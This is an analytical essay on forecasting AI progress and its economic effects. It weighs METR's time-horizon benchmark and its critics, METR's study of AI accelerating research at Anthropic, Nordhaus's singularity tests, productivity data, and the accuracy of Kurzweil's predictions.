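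Expert forecasts have underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments, to predict benchmark scores for 2025. On three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts gave the actual results probabilities of 21 to 44 per cent, and the superforecasters gave them 7 to 20 per cent. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

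The concern is that all of the results were on the high side. A single result given a 21 per cent chance would be unremarkable, since such results should happen about one time in five. But the results aren't independent, because the surge in language models after 2022 drove all of them. They also don't prove that extrapolation would have done better. Scores on these tests can't exceed 100 per cent, and in 2022 most of the tests had too short a history to fit a reliable curve.

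### Success rates

In May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in response to alarm over METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus has long criticised claims made for language models, and a year earlier he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had criticised how METR designed its tasks. His main objection in the 2026 article is that succeeding in half of all attempts is a low standard, since most employers would not keep software that failed that often.

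METR does publish a line for 80 per cent success, which Naam puts at 4 hours for Mythos Preview, about a quarter of the 50 per cent figure. With that ratio, METR's logistic curve has a simple form, in which doubling the odds of success halves the horizon. It can then be extended to stricter standards:

| Success rate | Odds of success | Horizon | Doublings below the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
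| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 4 hours | 2 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 51 minutes | 4.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 10 minutes | 6.6 |

A forecaster who requires 99 per cent success would therefore have to add about two years to every date at tenfold annual growth, or almost four years at the original pace. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a different curve, in which an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. This gives a similar result, with a 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth as long as the 50 per cent one. However, Marcus is right that nobody has good data for 95 or 99 per cent, so the last two rows assume that the curve keeps its shape there.

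An AI system with a 50 per cent success rate across a set of tasks can still be consistent on individual tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI system attempted the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 per cent of cases. If attempts were independent, METR's basic curve would predict about 60 per cent. A system that completes half of all four-hour tasks can therefore be quite dependable on many of them, but it is difficult for users to know in advance which ones.

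Marcus also argues that people were wrong to say Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart, because there is plenty of room left at 80 per cent. This is a good point, since with tasks of up to 30 hours, METR can still measure an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours much better than a 50 per cent horizon of 16. He adds that much of the recent improvement probably came from tools such as code interpreters rather than larger models. If so, the trend is weaker evidence of the effect of computing power, but it still records what the complete systems can do.

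### Realism and sampling

Nathan Witkin argues more broadly, in *Against the METR graph*, that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He draws partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A program must be able to score every answer, which rules out most work that calls for judgement. The tasks involve no cooperation or competition with other AI agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few penalize mistakes heavily.

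METR has measured one effect of this tidiness using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether AI can fix real problems in public software. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. An AI agent that passes 80 per cent of such tests would therefore produce acceptable work only about 40 per cent of the time. Code can give the right output and still be hard to read or break the project's conventions.

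The link between human time and difficulty is also weaker outside software. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found a low correlation between the two for questions about videos and doubted that the time horizon was a sound measure there. Mertens and others found in 2026 that human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An AI system's time horizon means very little if the system is as likely to fail at a ten-minute task as at a five-hour one.

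Witkin also complains that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own peers. If the sample makes every task seem twice as long as it is, all the horizons double and every forecast date moves by one doubling time, about four to seven months, but the growth rate stays the same. If the error depends on the length of the task, the growth rate changes too. This could happen because METR averages only successful attempts, and the people who finish long tasks may be unusually fast.

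Even then, the effect on the slope is probably modest. There are about ten doublings between one minute and 16 hours. If METR measured the short tasks correctly but underestimated the length of the longest ones by half, it would miss one of those doublings and get a growth rate about 10 per cent too low. An error of that size can't explain why the time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

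METR has accepted many of the limits that its critics describe. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa, the original paper's first author, published a note on what the time horizon doesn't show and how people had misread it. In March, METR's Alexander Barry examined how much the estimates depend on modelling choices. Witkin argues persuasively that METR's data on these tasks can't support conclusions about whole occupations. But he goes too far in dismissing the benchmark, because it still tracks a large improvement in how well AI does software work that people can specify clearly and check.

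### METR's study inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They wanted to know whether AI progress there was accelerating, and whether AI itself was the cause. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes them at length. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

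The main result is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it. METR's overall judgement, which covers only well-specified tasks, was also that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Some of its staff disagreed, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

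Much of the evidence comes from models that outsiders can't test. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could still see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. A forecaster working from released models may therefore learn about an acceleration many months late, or be unable to check whether it happened.

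METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Infobae reports METR's estimate of AI's share as about 80 per cent, with a lot of uncertainty. Taken literally, these numbers mean that progress in October 2026 would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. The 80 per cent doesn't apply to the whole year, because METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

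The result surprised METR because a marked acceleration had seemed unlikely. METR explains in a summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that research brings diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in computing, so other inputs would have to increase remarkably to speed up progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier forum post, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The post's explanation was that engineering is only part of researchers' work, experiments also need computing power, and better algorithms account for only part of progress.

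Employees report much more dramatic effects. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals don't speed up a company by the same amount. In July, Kwa had used a less subjective figure, Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher achieves, which is still not an estimate of how much the whole company speeds up.

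Readers can't check most of the case for METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR takes no payment for such studies, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its study is better evidence than Anthropic's own claims, but outsiders still have to take much of it on trust.

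### Other explanations for the speed-up

The choice of comparison period could explain part of the increase. Infobae reports METR's warning that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic spent much of this time catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the field as a whole. Record scores on Epoch AI's public index, which covers all companies, have stayed close to a straight line.

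According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because money also pays for experiments, data and more researchers. METR had access to Anthropic's figures on several of these inputs and still judged AI to be the main cause of the acceleration. Most of that evidence has been removed, so outsiders can't tell how the two estimates would compare on the same data.

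People could easily mistake the cause of a jump in AI performance, as the case of Claude Mythos Preview shows. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic achieved more than eight months of ordinary progress in two months with this model. It also quotes Anthropic's explanation, based on interviews with the people involved, that the advances came without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public.

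In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered several causes for the jump. One was an unusually large model, which would bring forward gains that Anthropic could not repeat at the same rate. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. Todd thought this kind of explanation was more plausible than AI-driven research. METR reached a different conclusion, but it was describing the following months and had internal data that Todd lacked.

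### Would the feedback keep going?

A one-off doubling in the pace of research would bring forecast dates forward, but an acceleration that feeds itself would make any forecast that assumes a constant rate far too slow. METR's Notes describe a July 2026 contribution in which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham present an economic model of how AI speeds up AI research and ask whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

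As with computers that help design computers, the gain in research speed has to outweigh the growing difficulty of each advance. METR's result suggests that Anthropic met this condition over the past year, if AI was the cause. The next generation may not meet it. Suppose coding takes up half of all research time and AI reduces that half to nothing. Research then goes twice as fast, but to speed it up further, AI has to take over some of the remaining work.

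Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement when choosing goals. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, and no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the study.

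Zvi reads the same findings as a warning that, on a naive extrapolation, full self-improvement may be less than a year away. He also quotes Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures on the share of research that Claude leads and got close to full automation by the end of 2027. That share can't exceed 100 per cent, so the trend can't continue indefinitely. If the parts that AI takes over last are also the hardest, growth will slow before the share reaches 100 per cent.

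### Records of real work at OpenAI and Google

Companies can also record how often AI succeeds at the tasks that their own researchers give it. OpenAI published such data in September 2026 and updated them in November, and Google released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam compared these records with METR's chart and found that AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

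Naam raised the OpenAI figure above the one the company reports to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools that AI agents use. Even so, time horizons estimated from the Epoch index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure (almost nine hours rather than 16 minutes) and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

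Part of the gap comes from comparing AI with different groups of people. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. If experts are ten times as fast, a three- to fourfold gap remains, or about two doublings. The tenfold difference still matters to a company, because AI would have to replace the work of its experts.

Growth could close even the full gap fairly soon. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at tenfold annual growth or about three years at the original pace. Naam's more serious finding is therefore that the internal measure is growing much more slowly. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon fell further behind both the METR trend and the AI 2027 scenario. If that continues, the dates people take from METR's chart will be too early for real research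 work, and the error will grow each year.

However, Google has published data for only one four-month period, which is short. The task mix may also have changed. Researchers who find that AI handles simple requests well will start giving it harder ones of the same length, and the success rate can then stay flat while the AI improves. METR avoids this by giving every model the same tasks. But researchers may not ask for things they expect to fail, which would make the internal success rates look too good. In November 2026, METR published further work on the gap between benchmarks and untidy real tasks. A fixed set of such tasks, timed with people who know the work, would show whether AI is improving at them more slowly or whether researchers have become more demanding.

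## Does faster computing change economies and societies at the same pace?

AI systems can improve on every test without much effect on what an economy produces. Economists noticed this with earlier computers. In 1987 Robert Solow, who won a Nobel Prize that year for his work on economic growth, wrote in a book review that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This became known as the Solow paradox. It concerns labour productivity, or output per hour worked, whose growth largely determines how fast living standards can rise.

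| Years | Growth in US output per hour, per year | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8% | 1.5 to 1.9 years |
| 1973–1979 | 1.2% | 3.2 years |
| 1979–1990 | 1.4% | 3.2 years until 1985, then 0.9 |
| 1990–1995 | 1.5% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2000 | 2.5% | 1.1 years |
| 2000–2005 | 3.0% | 1.1 years |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 2.1 years until 2015, then 3.7 (GPUs) |
| 2019–2026 | 2.2% | 3.7 years (GPUs, to 2022) |

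The productivity figures up to 2005 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*. The later ones come from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which reports the same agency's data. The doubling times come from Nordhaus and from Coyle and Hampton, and their periods match only roughly.

Computing improved fastest between 1985 and 1995, when productivity was growing at about half its postwar rate. From 1975 to 1995, the amount of computing a dollar could buy rose about 15,000-fold, while output per hour of work rose by 32 per cent.

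Productivity growth did speed up later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth* puts the rate at 1.7 per cent a year in 1981–1997 and 3.3 per cent in 1997–2005. Extra equipment per worker, including computers, accounted for 0.6 percentage points of the increase. Most of the rest came from multifactor productivity, the growth left over after counting equipment and workers' skills. By 2005, output per hour was about 13 per cent higher than it would have been at the old rate. Growth then fell to 1.4 per cent a year.

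*Halfway to the Singularity* goes further and claims that productivity grew more slowly in the second of any two consecutive periods of equal length. The table contradicts this, since productivity grew faster in 1995–2000 than in 1990–1995. But the essay's comparison of longer periods is sound, as productivity rose by 112 per cent from 1950 to 1984 and by 73 per cent from 1985 to 2019.

Ed Felten argues in a post for Princeton CITP that people don't value computing power for its own sake, so somebody has to find ways to turn it into things they do value, such as better health. He thinks each further doubling of computing power helps less with this.

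### How a fast-growing sector can add so little

Suppose a country's output takes 100 hours of work, 10 of them on computing and 90 on everything else, such as building, nursing and driving. If computing becomes twice as fast and people need the same amount of it, the total falls to 95 hours and output per hour rises by 5.3 per cent. After ten doublings, computing takes about a hundredth of an hour, and the tenth doubling raises output per hour by only 0.01 per cent. However fast computers become, output per hour can't rise by more than about 11 per cent in total, because the other 90 hours of work remain.

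In practice, people use more computing as it gets cheaper. Economists measure how much more with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 0.5, a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of computing raises the amount used, relative to everything else, by about 0.5 per cent. Here is the same economy after computing becomes 1,000 times cheaper:

| Elasticity of substitution | Computing's share of spending, initially 10% | Total output compared with before |
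|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.11 times |
| 0.5 | 0.35% | 1.23 times |
| 1 | 10% | 2.0 times |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16.5 times |

If the elasticity is below one, computing's share of spending shrinks and output has a ceiling. If it is exactly one, the share stays the same and each doubling adds another 7 per cent to output. If it is above one, computing's share grows until it dominates the economy, and output has no ceiling. A thousandfold improvement could therefore matter enormously or hardly at all, and we can't tell which from the computing trend.

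The economist William Baumol described the low-elasticity case in the 1960s. Musicians take as long to play a quartet as they did two centuries ago, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people still want concerts, spending shifts towards the sectors that improve slowly.

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for this pattern in 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information products were an exception. Their share rose in every period he examined while their prices fell, but the figures for the six categories in this group did not consistently show an elasticity above one.

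### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus also asked what would happen if businesses could easily replace workers with "information capital", meaning computers, software and similar assets. If the elasticity between the two is above one, this capital gradually takes over production, until output depends only on its quantity and quality. Let its quality improve at a rate h per year, and let people reinvest a fraction s of output. Then

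growth rate of output = h + s × R × e^(ht),

where R is the output per unit of capital at the start. Because better machines produce more machines, output follows a double exponential, the same kind of curve that Kurzweil fitted to computing. As the blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out, growth accelerates here even though the rate of innovation never changes.

In his example, quality improves by 10 per cent a year, the number of workers is constant and the elasticity is 1.25. After about 70 years, growth exceeds the range of his chart. Wages also rise steeply, even though workers' share of income falls almost to zero.

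Nordhaus defines the singularity as economic growth above 20 per cent a year. He derived tests from the model and applied them to US data up to about 2015:

| What he measured | What a singularity would require | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital | Above 1 | About 1, too uncertain to place on either side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Highest in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Failed |
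| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up about half a point a year since 2000 | Passed |
| Capital compared with output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Failed |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Rising, though the share of computers had recently fallen | Passed |
| Gains missing from official statistics | Fast productivity growth in industries that use information technology | No broad increase | Failed |

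In the model, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent. Nordhaus extended the recent trend and estimated that this would happen in 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach that level. He concluded that the singularity "is not near".

His results are good evidence that it had not begun by 2015. The projected date is much less well supported, because it comes from extending a straight line, whereas his own model predicts acceleration. The data also come from a period when computers did mainly routine work. If machines later became able to do most other jobs, the elasticity could change, and fifty years of earlier data would be of little use in predicting that change.

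In a forum discussion of the paper, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant took the results as evidence against an early singularity, though he still saw a meaningful chance of one soon. He put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at probably below 50 per cent. His near-term view seems a fairer reading of the tests than a forecast for 2100.

### The tests since 2015

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of these six tests every month and has added others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could rise if factories and data centres accumulated before they raised output much, but fall as each unit of capital eventually produced more in a fully automated economy. The ratio was one of the three tests that Nordhaus's data failed, and that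 failure may therefore be weak evidence about whether a singularity is coming.

In July 2026 the lab rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. The strong ones were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. However, the lab compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so a share that has risen steadily since the 1990s can be rated strong even if its rise has not sped up. Growth in output and productivity, which would show the effect most directly, was rated neutral. Overall, the lab found no decisive evidence so far.

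Workers' share of output was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which The Tribune reports as the lowest since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47 per cent went mostly to owners of capital. If that 47 per cent share grew by 0.47 points a year, the pace Nordhaus extrapolated, it would reach 80 per cent in about 2097, so eleven years of new data have hardly changed the date he projected.

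Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, which is faster than in the 2010s but close to the average of 2.1 per cent since 1947 reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output per hour has risen by about 16 per cent since late 2019, while training compute that doubles every five months would have risen about 75,000-fold over the same period.

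Some economists had expected clearer signs by now. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated 2025 productivity growth at 2.7 per cent, after new figures showed that the US economy had added only 181,000 jobs that year while output kept growing. He wrote that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". By August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth for 2025 at 2.1 per cent. That is still faster than in the 2010s, but one year of data is too noisy to show that a boom has started.

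### Two explanations for the delay

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that new technologies spread slowly. An AI model has to become a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to change how they work. In their view, faster progress in AI does little to speed up these steps. Electric motors brought large gains only after owners had rebuilt their factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take about as long, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want evidence of safety.

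Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson emphasise investment that official statistics miss. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, so it makes 90 units and measured output per worker falls by 10 per cent. The redesign is valuable, but statisticians don't count it as output. When it is finished, all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 0.9 to 1.2 units per worker, although the true improvement was 20 per cent. The economists call this path the productivity J-curve, after the dip and the steeper rise that follows.

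They estimated that counting hidden investment related to computers would make US productivity at the end of 2017 about 16 per cent higher than in official figures. This correction is substantial, but even if the whole gap had opened within twenty years, it would add only about 0.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Missing investment can explain part of the Solow paradox, but even with it included, output grew far more slowly than computing power.

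The two explanations lead to different predictions. If slow diffusion is the main cause, firms that use AI well should show gains fairly soon, and national productivity should rise gradually as others follow. If hidden investment is the main cause, firms that adopt AI should look less productive at first, and their measured productivity should later rise faster than their true productivity. Both could happen in a country at once, which makes them hard to separate in national figures.

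Both explanations assume that large gains will eventually arrive. *Halfway to the Singularity* quotes a less hopeful account from 2012 by Robert Gordon, an economist who studies American living standards. He argued that recent digital inventions had mostly been devices for entertainment and communication, which gave people new things to consume but did not replace labour. On that view, no delayed boom was coming. AI may be different, because companies are developing it specifically to do people's work.

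### Adoption and software output

Firms are adopting AI steadily, but more slowly than the technology is improving. According to figures published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on the same question in the US Census Bureau's business survey. At six points a year, the share would take almost ten more years to reach 80 per cent. This is only a rough estimate, since adoption often speeds up in the middle of an S-curve.

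Adoption figures also count a firm that uses AI occasionally the same as one that has reorganised around it. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that only about 13 per cent of working-age adults use the technology every day. The share of work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 5.7 per cent in mid-2025. If AI had doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would have been 5.7 per cent higher. The share of work hours will become a less useful measure if AI agents do more work unattended, because that work takes few human hours.

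Software development is a better place to look for effects, because programmers adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who started using AI tools with similar ones who had not. Coding activity, measured by the number of saved changes, rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative increase reached 140 per cent with agents that work alongside a programmer and 180 per cent with agents that work alone.

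Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan, developers started 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap for the latest tools, with 741 per cent more lines of code but 20 per cent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, since people still have to decide what to build, review the code and approve a release. They estimate the elasticity between AI and human effort at 0.25. In the 100-hour example, an elasticity that low would limit the gain in output to about 15 per cent, even if computing became free. The flat usage figures suggest another limit, because people have only so much time to use apps, however many are available.

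The study covers one industry, and counting releases may understate AI's effect. Each release may contain more improvements than it used to, and teams may need time to reorganise their reviews. If the J-curve is right, releases should catch up over the next few years. But the industry had eager users, cheap distribution and few regulators, and a 180 per cent increase in one step still led to only a 30 per cent increase in releases. Hospitals and construction firms are unlikely to turn AI into output more quickly.

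### What would change if machines replaced labour

So far, people have done the work that computers could not, so the 90 hours remained and fast progress in one part of the economy had a limited effect on the whole. Nordhaus uses aircraft to illustrate the difference between reducing human work and eliminating it. Going from two pilots per plane to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for pilots.

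Automation could push growth above past rates even if it doesn't replace everyone. Suppose machines take over 90 per cent of all tasks at negligible cost, and the people they displace move to the remaining tenth. Output can then rise tenfold. Growth from automation alone would average 4.7 per cent a year if this takes fifty years, and 12 per cent if it takes twenty. The US economy has never sustained 12 per cent growth in peacetime. A forecaster who expects bottlenecks can therefore still expect very fast growth, provided that automation is broad and quick enough.

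If machines could do everything, output would no longer depend on the number of workers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that a broad range of economic models predict explosive growth in this case. The simplest reason is that doubling the number of machines would double output. Suppose capital is worth three years of output and people reinvest a quarter of what they produce. Capital and output would then grow by about 8 per cent a year, ignoring wear on the machines. This rate would stay constant unless the machines improved, so replacing labour does not by itself produce runaway growth.

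Research could supply the improvement, although new ideas get harder to find. In the published version of Bloom and colleagues' paper, the measure of this difficulty, β, is 3.1 for the US economy. If the number of machine researchers grew in proportion to capital K, the feedback would follow two equations:

growth rate of K = s × A

growth rate of A = α × K / A^β.

Here A is output per unit of capital, s is the share of output reinvested and α is a constant. The equations have a solution in which A grows at the rate sA/(1 + β). This rate rises with A, so A grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity after (1 + β)/(s × A₀) years, where A₀ is its starting value. With the figures above, this happens about 49 years after machines can do everything. In this model, the increasing difficulty of research delays the explosion but can't prevent it, because the number of researchers also keeps growing.

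*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) also predicts infinite output by a finite date, but through a different mechanism. In its model, economic activity produces data, which allow firms to automate more tasks. The result requires people to keep saving at least some minimum share of their income, and it assumes that all sectors are alike. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so any such model must stop being accurate by the date it gives for infinite output. The prediction to take seriously is that growth would speed up well before then.

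Investors are spending as if a large change were likely. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and planned to spend roughly twice as much in 2026. They calculate that this spending makes sense if the firms expect a boom that raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. Companies with that much at stake have reason to study the question carefully, but companies have overinvested in new technologies before. Even if these firms are right, the limits shown in the 100-hour example can still apply to a 2.7-fold gain in one sector.

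The case for explosive growth therefore depends on the assumption that machines can replace people in every task the economy can't do without. If even one essential task still needs people, there is a ceiling again, although it may be very high. Nordhaus mentions laying hands on patients, reading bedtime stories and choosing presidential candidates. People might insist on a human for some of these even if a machine could do them well.

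Scarce materials and energy could have the same effect. Nordhaus doubts that they would, because the energy needed for a calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, the American computer of the 1940s. But computing is an unusually favourable case, since a calculation can use almost no material, unlike physical goods such as houses.

An indicator from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab comes close to testing the assumption. It splits each dollar spent on a product between capital and workers along the whole supply chain, including the factories that make the machines. Capital's share would approach 100 per cent in an industry whose machines could build more of themselves without human labour. In July 2026, the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry was below its level earlier this century.

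## How have predictions based on computing growth turned out?

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would commonly have computers built into their clothes and jewellery. For this to happen, chips had to keep getting cheaper, engineers had to turn them into small and useful devices, and people had to want to wear them. Predictions about daily life based on computing growth can fail at any of these steps. Forecasters have published hundreds of such predictions since the 1960s, and many of their target dates have passed.

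### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil describes the world of 2009, 2019 and later years in short, confident statements. Stuart Armstrong split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on Reddit and on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Nine of them graded the statements on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong (2013) reports in *Assessing Kurzweil* that 42 per cent of their grades were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, graded them more harshly.

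In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. Kurzweil had meanwhile graded himself on 2009, with a very different result:

| Grader | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
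|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Volunteers in 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The volunteers' grading rules were not especially harsh. In a second post, *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong explains that he allowed two extra years and gave full credit for obvious predictions. But he told graders not to give vague statements the benefit of the doubt. They had to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

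Kurzweil interprets his own predictions much more generously. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he marks his prediction about computers in clothes and jewellery correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their sleeves. He also cites a jacket with hidden pockets for gadgets. He calls his prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies "essentially correct", counting the printer on the desk and each core in a new processor as a computer.

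He labels predictions "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true within a year or two. He argues that this is fair because his critics had said such things were decades away or would never happen. He has a point about the critics. But almost anyone in 1999 could have predicted that computers would eventually get smaller, and extrapolating a curve is supposed to add the date.

The score also depends on how the text is divided into predictions. In an earlier self-assessment, reproduced in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the same book and rated 102 of them correct or essentially correct. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's graders marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got half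 the credit for a passage whose main claim had failed. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster, when one mistaken idea produces four dependent statements that are each counted as an error.

In a 2022 review of well-known futurists, Dan Luu, an engineer who writes about technology, checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia and found only 7 per cent accurate, an even lower score. The way graders treat predictions with several parts may help explain the difference. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 42 per cent chance of being right, all three will be right only 7 per cent of the time. Luu graded a different list, so the match with his figure is a coincidence, but the calculation shows how far scores can differ without either grader getting the facts wrong.

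The independent gradings are all well below 86 per cent. Armstrong still judged Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", because many of his predictions were specific and unlikely to come true by luck. The drop from 42 per cent for 2009 to 24 per cent for 2019 suggests that his method is less accurate over longer periods, although the two gradings used different statements and mostly different graders.

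### Where the errors fall

| Kind of prediction | Right by the date | Late or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Pocket devices with all-electronic memory (2009) | A 20-petaflop supercomputer (2009), about three years late; nanotube circuits in common use (2019), wrong |
| Devices | Portable computers as the main kind (2009) | Phone calls with 3D images projected into the eyes (2019), wrong |
| Machine abilities | A computer beats the world chess champion (1998) | Telephones that translate speech (2009), in common use only years later |
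| Social habits | Privacy remains a political issue (2019) | Intelligent roads for long-distance travel (2009), wrong |

The chess prediction comes from Kurzweil's first book, written in the 1980s. These examples aren't a full count, but the errors differ with the kind of prediction. When Kurzweil predicted how much computing would be available, his dates were usually a few years too early, as with his price-performance curve. He did worse when he named the technology that would supply it. A curve of calculations per dollar can't show whether future chips will use nanotubes or silicon.

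Kurzweil's predictions about devices were the least accurate. The volunteers who graded his 2019 list agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about virtual reality or simulated presence, and marked all five false. These products needed cheap computing, but they also needed comfortable displays and convincing artificial touch, for which Kurzweil had no comparable trend. Many people also didn't want to wear a screen on their face.

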